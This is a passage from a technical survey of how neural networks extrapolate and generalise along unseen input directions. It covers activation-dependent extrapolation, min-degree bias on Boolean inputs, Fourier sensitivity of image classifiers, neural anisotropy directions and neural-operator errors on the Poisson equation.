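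Like the ridge penalty, both remedies push the response towards zero, which is correct only if the true response is zero. This is reasonable for projected MNIST, since the digit classes do not differ along the directions the projection removed. It is wrong in the a = b example, because it gives b a slope of 1.5 instead of 1. Networks trained from different random seeds would also come to agree on 1.5, so their agreement would not be evidence that they are right.

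### Straight lines outside the training range

Removing the leftover weights does not determine how the fitted function behaves where there are no data. In a ReLU network, the output eventually changes linearly with distance along any half-line from the origin, because beyond some distance each unit stays either on or off.

Xu and colleagues showed that the predictions of ReLU networks can quickly become linear along rays from the origin. They proved this for two-layer networks in the infinitely wide limit, where training is equivalent to kernel regression. The slope along a ray comes within ε of its final value at a distance proportional to 1/ε. In finite networks, straight lines fitted to the predictions outside the training range explained more than 99% of the variance. ReLU networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root rules. With suitable training settings,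 they did extrapolate the sum of absolute values |x₁| + … + |x_d|, which bends at the origin but is straight along every ray.

A straight-line prediction is correct only if its slope is also right. Xu and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network in the same limit learns a linear rule everywhere, given enough data, if the training distribution covers a connected region that meets every ray from the origin. As few as 2d examples can be enough if they consist of d perpendicular vectors and their negatives. The negatives are necessary because a ReLU network can represent both y = x and y = |x|, which are identical for positive x.

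Networks extrapolate differently with other activation functions, which determine how a unit turns its signal into an output. Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolated well when the activation resembled the true rule. Networks of tanh units, which level off on both sides, could extrapolate a tanh rule if the training range was wide enough. Two-layer networks of units that square their signal extrapolated a quadratic rule, but four-layer networks of the same units did not, because extra layers produce polynomials of higher degree.

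Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, made similar measurements for GELU, a smooth activation common in Transformers. They trained networks with one hidden layer on y = x² for x between −3 and 3, and found that the outputs usually grow on both sides of this range. A GELU unit passes a large positive signal through almost unchanged and turns a large negative one into almost zero, so units with positive input weights control the output far to the right, and units with negative input weights control it far to the left. In one network with 64 units, 34 had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones. Its final slopes were 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. At x = 200 and x = −200, where the true value is 40,000, its outputs were about 1,100 and 1,180.

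Of 15 GELU networks with widths from 4 to 128, 14 grew on both sides. In the other, every input weight ended up positive, so the output levelled off on the left. A network of sigmoid units, which are bounded, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the largest value in training was 9. These measurements used a single input variable, and there is no theorem here for GELU like the one for ReLU. Testing slightly outside the training range can also mislead. Up to x = 6, the GELU network followed the parabola more closely than the ReLU and sigmoid networks did, because two straight lines with opposite slopes approximate a parabola quite well over a short distance.

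As inputs become less like the training data, some deep networks' predictions move towards a constant instead of continuing in a straight line. Rocha and colleagues discuss experiments by Kang and colleagues that found this on eight datasets, with the constant close to the best single prediction for the whole training set. Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference to bounded outputs, normalisation layers (which rescale signals inside the network) and high-dimensional inputs. They limit their claim about divergence to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation.

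### A frozen binary input and the lowest-degree fit

A binary input can't move far outside its training range, so binary data make it possible to study which rule a network learns separately from the effect of distance. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) proposed a test in which one bit is fixed during training and varies afterwards. If each bit is written as 1 or −1, any function of the bits is a weighted sum of products of bits. The degree of a product is the number of bits in it.

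If the true rule is x₁x₂ and x₂ = 1 in every training example, all the rules in the table fit the training data exactly.

| Fitted rule | Output at x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 | Squared error whenever x₂ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ (true rule) | −1 | 0 |
| x₁ (lowest degree) | 1 | 4 |
| ½x₁ + ½x₁x₂ (smallest squared coefficients) | 0 | 1 |

Abbe and colleagues hypothesised that gradient descent tends towards the low-degree fit, x₁, in architectures such as Transformers and multilayer perceptrons (plain fully connected networks). If so, for true rules with outputs of ±1, half the mean squared error over all inputs would equal the *Boolean influence* of the frozen bit, which is the probability that flipping the bit changes the rule's output. The influence of x₂ on x₁x₂ is 1, the maximum. In their experiments, half the mean squared error generally stayed close to the influence. The low-degree fit is simple,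 but its error can be larger than that of always outputting zero. In the table, its error is four times that of the fit with the smallest squared coefficients.

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to any set of missing bit combinations. Among all the rules that fit the training data, the *min-degree interpolator* is the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients on products of the highest degree, with ties broken by the same sum at the next-highest degree, and so on. Exactly one rule meets this definition.

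They proved that random-feature models approach this rule as the number of features and then the number of inputs, d, grow, provided that the target function depends on a fixed number of bits and the activation meets certain conditions. The proof starts from the fact that random features express high-degree products weakly. When the random weights have variance 1/d, the squared coefficient of a product of k bits in a typical feature is of order d^(−k), so representing that product requires output weights with a squared length of order d^k. For d = 100, that is about 100 for a single bit and about 10,000 for a product of two. Gradient descent from zero reaches the fit with the smallest weights, so it uses x₁ instead of x₁x₂.

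A different mechanism operates in linear networks with several layers. The training data cannot separate the slope of a frozen bit from the model's constant term, and a one-layer linear model that starts from zero splits their combined effect equally. In a two-layer network with small initial weights, the gradient on the final constant term is large from the start, while the gradients on all the other weights are as small as the initial weights, so the constant term absorbs the effect before the other weights move much. Abbe and colleagues prove that the response to the frozen bit vanishes as the initial weights approach zero, provided the relative sizes of the initial weights in the two layers meet a certain condition. They conjecture the same for deeper linear networks.

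Transformers also came close to the min-degree interpolator in experiments with 15 bits. In one, the true rule was x₁x₂ and the training data contained every string of bits except those with x₁ = x₂ = −1. The Transformer learned almost exactly x₁ + x₂ − 1, which equals x₁x₂ on all the training data but gives −3 instead of 1 when both bits are −1.

The same preference can lead to errors even on a simple majority vote. Suppose the true rule is the majority of three voters, and voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in training. The min-degree interpolator is then (x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2. If the first two voters vote −1 and the third votes 1, the interpolator gives 1, although the majority is −1.

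The tendency to favour low-degree products is stronger in some networks than in others. Abbe and colleagues found that it was weaker in a multilayer perceptron with four hidden layers, and that very large learning rates left larger coefficients on high-degree products. In random-feature models with ReLU units, the difficulty of expressing a product rises less steadily with its degree. Units that square their signal express single bits no more strongly than products of two, so they do not favour degree 1 over degree 2.

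### Inputs with more than two values

Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, showed that the preference for low degree often fails when inputs take more than two values. In their simplest example the true output is always 1, and the input x₁ is also 1 throughout training. The lowest-degree fit is the constant 1, which does not respond to x₁ at all. They prove that a random-feature model with activation (1 + z)² instead converges to

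(2/5)x₁ + 3/5

if the other inputs take at least three values each. The model thus attributes two fifths of the output to an input that never varied and has no effect on the true output. The fraction depends on the activation, as they found in simulations with 15 real-valued inputs and 1,024 features.

| Activation | Constant term | Coefficient of x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| (1 + z)² | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| ReLU | 0.56 | 0.43 |
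| ReLU minus 1 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Sigmoid | 0.99 | 0.01 |

All five models fit the same data, which contain no information about x₁. Pushkin and colleagues attribute the change to the other inputs, which have no effect on the true output. The model must keep its output from varying with these inputs, and this requirement acts as an extra penalty on the weights. With real-valued inputs, the penalty can favour a rule other than the lowest-degree one.

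The preference for low-degree fits returns in some settings. Pushkin and colleagues prove convergence to a lowest-degree fit when the random weights inside the features are very small, the number of inputs is fixed, and the activation is a polynomial with no missing terms. In simulations with very small weights, four of the five activations gave the constant rule, but ReLU still gave x₁ a coefficient of 0.43. Even a lowest-degree fit can depend on the frozen input. When the true rule was x₂² + x₂ + 1 and x₁ was always 1, terms involving x₁ could appear without raising the degree, and the trained model contained some. The preference also holds for inputs that take n values if those values are complex numbers evenly spaced around a circle, the most direct generalisation of the two-valued case.

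Transformers gave mixed results. With inputs from −2 to 2, a true output of 1 and x₁ frozen at 1, a Transformer learned to ignore x₁. In another experiment each input was −1, 0 or 1, the true rule was x₁x₂, and at least one of x₁ and x₂ was 1 in every training example. The lowest-degree fit is again x₁ + x₂ − 1, but the Transformer settled close to

½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²),

which has degree 4. This rule is wrong too, but less so. Over the four combinations of x₁ and x₂ missing from training, its mean squared error is 1.5, compared with 6.25 for the lowest-degree fit. At a learning rate ten times smaller, the coefficients had still not settled after six million steps, although they did not appear to be heading for the lowest-degree fit either.

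No single rule describes how networks fill in missing data. On binary inputs, some architectures learn a function close to a low-degree polynomial. On other inputs, the learned function can depend on the activation and perhaps on the learning rate.

### Inputs longer than those in training

Longer inputs create unseen directions too. When a model is trained to add three-digit numbers, the fourth digit never varies, so it can be treated as a frozen input. Abbe and colleagues studied this problem with parity, the product of all the bits. They trained only on strings with at most r entries equal to −1, which limits the number of entries that matter while keeping the string length fixed.

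On such strings, some rule of degree r or less always agrees with the true rule. For parity on k bits, with r smaller than k, Abbe and colleagues prove that the squared error of the lowest-degree fit exceeds the square of the binomial coefficient C(k − 1, r). For k = 15 and r = 6, this bound is 3,003², or about 9 million, although the correct output is always 1 or −1. They also trained a multilayer perceptron on 15-bit parity. As they reduced r, the coefficient of the full product shrank and the coefficients of lower-degree products grew.

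In *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined how a Transformer's representation of each symbol's position affects this problem. In a simplified model, they compared absolute positions, which have separate parameters for each place in the input, with relative positions, which have one parameter for each distance between places. With absolute positions and very small initial weights, the parameters that link two positions beyond the training length converge to zero. With relative positions, short inputs train parameters that longer inputs also use, so the model can generalise if the true rule needs only distances that occurred in training.

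In experiments, real Transformers that used only relative positions were trained to copy strings of one to five symbols but failed on strings of six to ten. Chen and colleagues then built a variant that compares each symbol's distance from markers such as "+" and "=". It copied the longer strings correctly, and after training on four-digit addition it reached nearly perfect accuracy on five-digit addition. The variant succeeded because its design reflects the fact that the same procedure applies to the additional digits as to the earlier ones.

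### Why fitting the data cannot be enough

Chen and colleagues also give a general impossibility argument. Suppose ten inputs lie outside the training subspace and each has a yes-or-no label. There are 1,024 ways to label them, all compatible with the training data. Whatever a model predicts for the ten inputs, it is right about five of them on average across the 1,024 labellings. No training method can improve on this average, so any success must come from assumptions that favour some labellings over others.

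Despite this argument, some guesses can still be better than others in practice, since real rules are not a random selection from all possible labellings. An example adapted from Chen and colleagues shows how an assumption can help. Let the true rule be 4x₁ + 3x₂, with x₂ = 0 throughout training. The simplest fit is 4x₁, which does not depend on x₂. But if the architecture passes only the combination 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂ to the rest of the model, fitting the data requires a slope of 5 on that combination, and the model recovers 4x₁ + 3x₂ exactly. If the true rule were 4x₁ − 3x₂, the same architecture would fit the training data equally well but give the wrong response to x₂.

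The impossibility applies only when the training data do not vary at all in the missing direction. Chen and colleagues stress that having a few long examples is different from having none, since even a few can rule out a fit that ignores the later digits.

### When coverage limits the error

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Semigroup-JEPA*, prove how much variation can help, and under what condition. Their model predicts the motion of objects from images and receives the strength of gravity, g, as an extra input. In a mathematical appendix, they study a simplified version in which the error in the learned law of motion is a matrix E(g). Suppose that this error changes linearly with gravity, so that E(g) = E₀ + gE₁, and that gravity in training has mean μ and variance σ². The squared error at a new value g* is then at most

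1 + (g* − μ)²/σ²

times the average squared error in training. The ratio of squared displacement to training variance also appeared in the linear theory of label noise, but here it limits errors from any source.

| Gravity at test | Factor for μ = 4, σ = 0.5 | Factor for μ = 4, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 145 | 10 |

The factor is infinite when σ = 0. If every training example has g = 9.8, the error could be (g − 9.8)E₁, which is zero throughout training and nonzero at any other gravity. Liu and colleagues prove the same for laws built from any fixed list of functions of g. They average the products of these functions over the training data to form a matrix that takes the place of the covariance matrix. If this matrix has a direction with zero variance and the test condition has a component along it, a model with zero training error can still have a nonzero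 test error. The direction adds no test error if the test condition has no component along it.

The bound holds only if the model's error really is a combination of the functions on the list. Liu and colleagues prove that giving a network the value of g does not ensure this. Suppose a model fits the data at g = 3, 4 and 5. Adding

Q(g − 3)(g − 4)(g − 5)/210

to its law of motion changes nothing at those three values, but at g = 10 it changes the law by Q, which can be any matrix. The altered model is just as smooth as the original, and it has the same training error.

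For an object in free flight, position and velocity depend linearly on gravity over any number of time steps. A predictor that works with those two quantities and is linear in gravity therefore satisfies the condition. But a deep network that learns its own representation from images may not depend linearly on gravity. Even the true motion can stop being linear in gravity once the object hits a wall.

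## Experiments on images with perturbations along chosen directions

Researchers can test these ideas on real data by moving a test image along any chosen direction and checking whether an image classifier's predicted class changes. Many of these experiments use waves, which are regular patterns of light and dark stripes. Any greyscale image is a sum of these waves, and its Fourier transform lists how much of each wave it contains. Low-frequency waves have a few broad stripes and represent large regions of light and dark, while high-frequency waves have many narrow stripes and represent fine detail.

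Sine waves suit the study of low-variance directions because they are close to the principal directions of natural images. If the covariance between two pixels depends only on the displacement between them, and one ignores the edges of the image, the waves are exactly the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so variance falls steeply as frequency rises. A common approximation is that variance is inversely proportional to the square of the frequency. Under this approximation, in an image 32 pixels wide, the variance along a wave with 16 cycles is 1/256 of the variance along a wave with one cycle. A perturbation of fixed length is therefore 16 times as many standard deviations along the 16-cycle wave as along the one-cycle wave.

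### Adding one wave at a time

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, took a wave U of length 1 and added it to test images X to produce

X + rvU,

where v sets the length of the perturbation and r is randomly 1 or −1. They did this separately in each colour channel, measured the error rate, and moved on to the next wave. Plotting the error rate against horizontal and vertical frequency gives a *Fourier heat map*, with the lowest frequencies at the centre.

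The table gives their results for networks trained in the ordinary way, with random flips and crops but no added noise. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the typical change is the root mean square of the change over the pixels of one channel.

| Network and dataset | Length v | Typical change per pixel | Accuracy without a wave | Result with a wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.13 | 96% | High error at all but the lowest frequencies |
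| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 15.7 | 0.07 | 76% | Accuracy below 30% for the most harmful waves |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 24 | 0.11 | 76% | Accuracy below 10% for some waves |

People can still recognise the objects in the ImageNet pictures with the strongest waves. The ImageNet heat map covered only waves with up to 31 cycles across the image, although an image 224 pixels wide can hold up to 112. The network was therefore sensitive to waves much coarser than the finest ones such an image can hold.

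In *AUGMIX*, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) made a similar map for another Wide ResNet, using the whole CIFAR-10 test set for each wave. The network made errors on about 5% of unaltered images and withstood low-frequency waves, but its error rate exceeded 80% at high frequencies, compared with 90% for random guessing among the ten classes. Both papers also found that augmentation changes these maps, mostly by reducing the errors at high frequencies.

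The experimenters chose the waves without reference to any particular network. Such a direction would usually have little effect on the fully connected networks that Melamed and colleagues analysed, because the leftover initial weights point in random directions. But these experiments used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image. A regular wave can therefore produce the same response everywhere, and these responses add up.

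Training may also teach a network to respond strongly to fine detail. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on heavily filtered images. The classifiers exceeded 50% accuracy on images containing only high-frequency detail that people could hardly see, and 30% on images containing only blurred blobs of colour. As in Prach and Lampert's experiments on CIFAR-10, the low-variance directions contained useful information. If a network has learned to use this information, an added wave many times larger than the usual variation can overwhelm the rest of the image. In this case, the training data do contain evidence about the direction, but only over a narrow range.

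### Measurements on more recent models

The 2019 heat maps cover networks that are old and small by current standards. Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly use noise within a band of frequencies, or standard sets of corrupted images, instead of mapping the error rate for each wave separately.

In *FastDINOv2*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small vision transformer as a baseline on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They used DINOv2, a training method that needs no labels, and then fitted a linear classifier to the transformer's outputs using only clean images. The table compares this baseline's accuracy with that of Yin and colleagues' ordinarily trained networks. Each corruption figure is an average over several severities.

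| Test images | Main frequencies changed | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | DINOv2, ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 96% | 76% | 79% |
| Brightness | low | 95% | 70% | 71% |
| Fog | low | 90% | 57% | 47% |
| Contrast | low | 82% | 44% | 51% |
| Shot noise | high | 68% | 43% | 31% |
| Impulse noise | high | 54% | 42% | 27% |

The DINOv2 model averaged 53% accuracy on low-frequency corruptions, 42% on mid-frequency ones and 33% on high-frequency ones. This ordering matches the heat maps, but the corruptions also differ in size, so frequency may not fully explain it. For the ImageNet ResNet-50, reduced contrast was almost as harmful as noise.

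Newer training methods have not removed the problem in small classifiers. In *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Ueno, Hayashi and Kato, 2026), a ResNet-18 reached 96.1% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and averaged 78.2% over 19 kinds of corruption. Yin and colleagues' earlier network scored 96.3% on clean images and averaged 77.3% over 15 kinds of corruption. For their heat maps, Ueno and colleagues reported only how much the error rate rose when they removed 90% of the network's weights. With one common way of choosing which weights to remove, it rose by 10% of its previous value at low frequencies and by 4% at high frequencies.

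Models also differ mainly at high frequencies. *The Shape of Events* (2026) measured ImageNet accuracy under noise confined to one frequency band at a time. A model trained to make more use of edges held up better than its comparison model mostly in the upper half of the frequency range, while noise in the lower half hurt both similarly. Adversarial fine-tuning trains a model on perturbations designed to fool it. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) found that this training made the first layer of CLIP, a widely used model that matches images to text, filter out high frequencies.

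Results from CIFAR-10 do not transfer exactly to larger images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) examined the frequencies in adversarial perturbations. The perturbations for an ordinarily trained vision transformer on ImageNet had less high-frequency content than those for the corresponding CIFAR-10 model. They also had more prominent middle frequencies than the perturbations for the two other ImageNet models tested.

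Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, fit the pattern least well. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) added random noise to images from SEEDBench, a set of multiple-choice questions. High-frequency noise changed the models' answers about as often as low-frequency noise did. Their gradient-based attack, which could change each pixel by at most 8/255, succeeded more than 79% of the time whether it could use all frequencies, only low ones or only high ones. Images vary most along low-frequency directions, so a model can be vulnerable along high-variance directions too.

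### Equal variance but unequal accuracy

The heat maps also do not separate the effect of variance from that of architecture. A convolutional network treats high and low frequencies differently whatever the training data, so the architecture could cause an error rate that rises with frequency. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, separated the two effects by constructing datasets with the same variances but in different directions.

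Each dataset consisted of artificial 32 by 32 greyscale images, with 10,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They chose a direction v of length 1 and generated each image as

x = εyv + w,

where the label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and w is random noise with standard deviation σ in every direction perpendicular to v. In the main experiment ε = 1 and σ = 3. The variance along v is then 1, the variance in each of the other 1,023 directions is 9, and only the component along v carries information about the label. The correct rule is simply to check whether that component is positive. Choosing another v rotates the whole dataset without changing any eigenvalue or making the rule more complicated.

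*Neural Anisotropy Directions* tested several well-known convolutional networks on such datasets, using a different wave as v each time. All except LeNet, a small network from the 1990s, fitted nearly 100% of the training images, but test accuracy depended strongly on v. Even DenseNet, a much larger network, generalised for only a few of the waves, and the waves that allowed generalisation differed between architectures. The paper's supplement reports that logistic regression always generalised perfectly, whatever the direction and noise level. The deep networks other than LeNet also generalised without noise, but their accuracy fell as the noise increased.

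Much of the difference came from pooling layers, which combine neighbouring values and pass on fewer numbers than they receive. If a layer replaces each pair of neighbouring values with its average, a wave at one eighth of the highest possible frequency becomes indistinguishable in the output from one at seven eighths. The averaging also leaves the slower wave with about 25 times the power of the faster one, so little noise covers label information in the slower wave, while noise from the slower wave nearly hides label information in the faster one.

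Earlier layers could in principle prevent this loss by removing the noise and amplifying the informative wave before pooling. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show that gradient descent may be slow to find this solution. In a simplified linear model of pooling, they compare the curvature of the loss due to the label signal with the largest curvature due to noise. The ratio is

ε²m²/(σ² max m²),

where m is the strength with which the pooling filter passes the informative wave, and the maximum is over all waves. The input variances are the same for every v, but m² is not, so the architecture can make a direction harder to learn even though its variance has not changed. When they removed the pooling layers from the real networks, accuracy became similar across frequencies.

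They also ranked directions for an architecture without using any training data. For many random sets of initial weights, they computed the gradient ∇f of the network's output with respect to its input, then averaged the matrix ∇f∇fᵀ over these sets. Its eigenvectors, ordered from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, are the *neural anisotropy directions*. The untrained network typically responds most along the first ones. When v was one of these directions, test accuracy fell steadily from the first direction to the last, whereas it had not fallen steadily as frequency increased. For ResNet-18, many of the leading directions combined several widely separated frequencies rather than being low-frequency waves.

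Experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that the ranking of neural anisotropy directions also matters for real photographs. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images altered so that a tiny component along two consecutive directions identified each image's class, then tested it on unaltered images. When the component lay along the first directions in the ranking, accuracy was very low because the network relied on that component and used few of the other useful features. When it lay along the last directions, the network learned to classify the photographs almost as if the training images had not been altered.

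In another experiment, they reversed the order of these directions in every training and test image, so that an image's component along the first direction became its component along the last, and so on. This preserves all the information in the images and the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix. The networks still fitted the training images almost perfectly, but their test accuracy fell substantially.

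Variance in the data therefore cannot be the only cause of poor generalisation along particular directions. In a related experiment, *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) reversed the frequencies of the training images and measured how far an image had to move along each direction to change class. The distances did not reverse exactly, which again suggests that the architecture contributes. Other architectures can have the opposite bias. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) trained image-generating models on small datasets that each varied along only one direction, and found that a widely used network had difficulty with low-frequency data.

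The artificial datasets test a network on images from the same distribution as its training images, so they measure something different from the heat maps. They show which informative directions a network can learn from a limited number of examples, but not how it responds when an input moves much further along a direction than the training images did.

### Failures inside the training range

The strongest evidence that variance is not a full explanation is that some networks fail at small changes well within the range of their training data. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on about half a million computer-generated images of objects in 11 categories. They chose the camera's position, aim, rotation and field of view at random from wide ranges, along with the position, size, aim and colour of one to four lights.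 Each object appeared in 1,000 images, and its category was uncorrelated with the camera or the lighting.

The first experiment was a search, starting from a correctly classified image, for a nearby camera setting within the training range at which the network made a mistake. The search generated random variations of the camera setting, kept those that most reduced the network's confidence in the correct category, and generated new variations around them, for up to 15 rounds. A second experiment applied the same search to the lighting.

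| Network | Accuracy on random test images | Camera search succeeded | Average camera change | Lighting search succeeded | Average lighting change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75% | 71% | 1.8% | 42% | 6.5% |
| ResNet designed to tolerate shifts | 80% | 53% | 2.2% | 25% | 6.7% |
| Vision transformer | 58% | 85% | 1.3% | 65% | 4.6% |

The changes are given as percentages of the training range. The mistakes on random test images did not cluster at unusual camera positions either, although one might expect them to if the networks had simply seen too few upside-down objects or extreme viewpoints.

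These success rates come from a worst-case search, not from random small camera movements. The ResNet-18 misclassified a quarter of random test images, so many of the images it classified correctly must have been close to ones it misclassified. A network with 99% accuracy might have given a much lower success rate. Madan and colleagues also found such failures near ImageNet photographs, for a ResNet-18 and CLIP, using software that estimates how a scene would look from a slightly different viewpoint. They note that these altered photographs are only approximately within the training distribution.

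Wide ranges also do not guarantee dense coverage. A scene with one light has 21 adjustable numbers, and covering every combination of just two values for each would take about two million images, far more than 1,000. The network can also learn from other objects, but many combinations of camera, lighting and shape will still be far from any training image. These gaps do not show up in the covariance matrix, since the training data varied in every camera and lighting direction.

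Madan and colleagues showed these gaps more clearly in a simpler experiment, in which they trained fully connected networks to separate two classes of random points. Every coordinate was between −10 and 10 in one class and between 20 and 40 in the other. Although the networks were more than 99% accurate on new random points, the search found a mistake near almost every correctly classified point until the training set became very large. Robustness required almost a hundred times as many examples in 100 dimensions as in 20, and in 500 dimensions, 10 million examples were not enough.

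In 100 dimensions, the average of a point's coordinates is almost always close to the middle of its class's range. For the first class, this average has a standard deviation of only 0.58. A point with every coordinate equal to 5 is inside the permitted range, but its average is nearly nine standard deviations from the class mean, so a training set would practically never contain a point like it. The data as a whole still vary greatly along the direction in which all coordinates increase together, because that direction separates the two classes. Measuring the overall variance would therefore not reveal the lack of training points between the classes.

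Madan and colleagues interpret their results as support for a different theory, in which most points in high-dimensional data lie close to a true boundary between classes, so a slight error in the learned boundary affects many of them. In the artificial data, the mistakes were close to the edge of a class, as this theory predicts. They could not check this for the rendered objects because there is no simple way to define the true boundary between two kinds of object.

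Robustness also depended on the initial weights. Madan and colleagues retrained a network that had become robust on 20-dimensional data. When they used new random initial weights and the same examples, the search succeeded 99% of the time. When they kept the original initial weights and sampled new examples, it succeeded 8% of the time.

### From single waves to natural changes

Fog, a change of viewpoint or a poor camera alters many waves at once, by amounts that depend on the image. A heat map can predict the effect of such a change only if the network's responses to the separate waves add up, and in a deep network they may not when the perturbation is large.

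Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images containing random noise that had, on average, the same strength as fog in every wave. The network became less sensitive to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog was 46%, compared with 74% for an ordinarily trained network. Fog changes the waves in a coordinated way that washes out the picture, and the random noise did not reproduce that coordination.

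Wani and colleagues measured how everyday image changes, such as shifts and rotations, affect vision-language models. Rotating an image changed the answer of Qwen3-VL-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, in 12% of cases. Of 6,986 rotated images, the answer changed from right to wrong for 390 and from wrong to right for 262. Accuracy therefore fell by only about two percentage points, much less than the share of changed answers would suggest.

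At least one of the tested changes altered the model's answer for 37.6% of the images. These changes included placing text over the image, and some of that text stated an answer and may have acted as an instruction. Larger models were not reliably more stable. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the figure was 47% with 4 billion parameters and 67% with 12 billion.

Shifting an image so that pixels moved off one edge reappeared at the opposite edge changed 6% of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers. Such a shift moves the waves that make up the image but doesn't change their strength, so an unusually large amount of any one wave can't explain the changed answers. The seam where the old edges meet may explain some of them.

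## Experiments on simulated physical systems

In a simulated physical system, researchers can perturb the input in any direction and run the simulator again to measure the true response. They also generate the training inputs, so they can choose how much those inputs vary along each direction, including not at all. When researchers instead add a wave to a photograph, they have to assume that the correct label stays the same, and they can't choose how much the training photographs varied along that wave.

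Many of these experiments use partial differential equations, which link a quantity's rates of change in space and time. A *neural operator* is a network that maps one function to another, for example the heat supplied at each point of a metal plate to the temperature at each point. *Extending Neural Operators* (Quackenbush and Atzberger, 2026) describes how such a network learns from pairs of input and output functions. A computer stores each function as a list of values at grid points, so principal directions mean the same thing as they do for images.

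### An exact error formula for the Poisson equation

The Poisson equation gives the steady temperature u that results from a heat source f. On a square whose opposite edges join, each wave in the source produces the same wave in the temperature, with its amplitude divided by ω², where ω is 2π times the number of cycles per unit of length. If the square has side 1, the amplitude of a wave with one cycle shrinks by a factor of 39, and that of a wave with ten cycles by a factor of 3,948. Fine patterns nearly vanish from the temperature because heat has only a short distance to flow between hot and cold regions.

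Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition*, trained a model with the same structure. It multiplies wave i by h(ωᵢ²), where h is a polynomial of degree 40 whose coefficients training adjusts, and the ideal h(ω²) is 1/ω². If fᵢ is the amplitude of wave i in the source, the squared error is exactly

Σᵢ ωᵢ² (1/ωᵢ² − h(ωᵢ²))² fᵢ².

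The leading ωᵢ² appears because Dong and Cheng measured the error in the temperature's gradient. The rest is the squared slope error times the squared displacement, as in the linear theory of covariate shift. But here the equation gives the correct slope, so one can calculate the slope error from the trained model instead of estimating it from the training variance.

The training sources contained only waves with wavenumbers (cycles across the square) up to 12. Beyond 12, the data do not directly constrain h, and its values depend on how the fitted polynomial continues. Four experiments compared the measured error with quantities taken from the formula.

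| Experiment | Test sources | Quantity compared with the error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Same waves as in training | Average mismatch in the training band × size of source | 0.98 |
| B | Waves up to wavenumber 28 added | Average mismatch in the training band × size of in-band part | 0.31 |
| B | Waves up to wavenumber 28 added | Size of the part outside the training band | 0.94 |
| C | Training waves only, with energy moved to low or high frequencies | Mismatch weighted by each source's own energy | 1.00 |
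| D | Changes B and C combined | Size of the part outside the training band | typically 0.91 to 0.98 |

Experiment B is the one that tests unseen directions. When the test sources contained unfamiliar waves, the energy in those waves accounted for most of the variation in error between sources, and the in-band terms accounted for little. The correlation in experiment C is perfect because the weighted mismatch equals the error when a source has no energy outside the band, so it is not an independent finding. In experiment D, the average frequency of a source's in-band part had almost no correlation with the error, so it cannot replace the full formula.

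The correlation can be high even when the unfamiliar waves cause only small errors. The mean errors in experiment D, in units of 10⁻⁵, were as follows.

| In-band part of the source | Without waves outside the band | With waves outside the band |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.39 | 5.80 |
| Mostly low frequencies | 5.56 | 5.70 |
| Mostly high frequencies | 0.77 | 1.28 |

The Poisson equation damps fine detail, so a model's errors on high-frequency waves have little effect on the solution. On a square of side 1, a model that ignored a wave with 20 cycles would make an error of 1/ω, or 0.008, per unit of amplitude. Getting a one-cycle wave wrong by 10% would produce twice that error. The same gap in the training data would cause larger errors for an equation that preserved or amplified fine detail.

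The model in experiment C was also a poor solver. For ordinary inputs, its error was about 0.18 times the size of the source. If the square has side 1, which fits the reported eigenvalues, a model that always returned zero would have an error of at most 1/(2π), or about 0.16, times the size of the source. The experiment confirms that the formula accounts for the error, but the model was too inaccurate to be useful.

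The result is hard to extend to other networks for two reasons. First, the calculation requires the correct slope for every wave, which is available only when the equation is known and simple enough. Second, the model is a spectral filter that can only rescale each wave, whereas a general network can turn an input at one frequency into an output at another.

### Missing frequencies in general neural operators

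Two standard designs lack this restriction. In each layer, a *Fourier neural operator* (FNO) splits its signal into waves, applies learned weights to a fixed number of the lowest-frequency ones, and recombines them before a nonlinear step. A *DeepONet* uses one network to compute coefficients from the input function and another to compute basis functions at each output location. Its prediction is the sum of the basis functions weighted by the coefficients.

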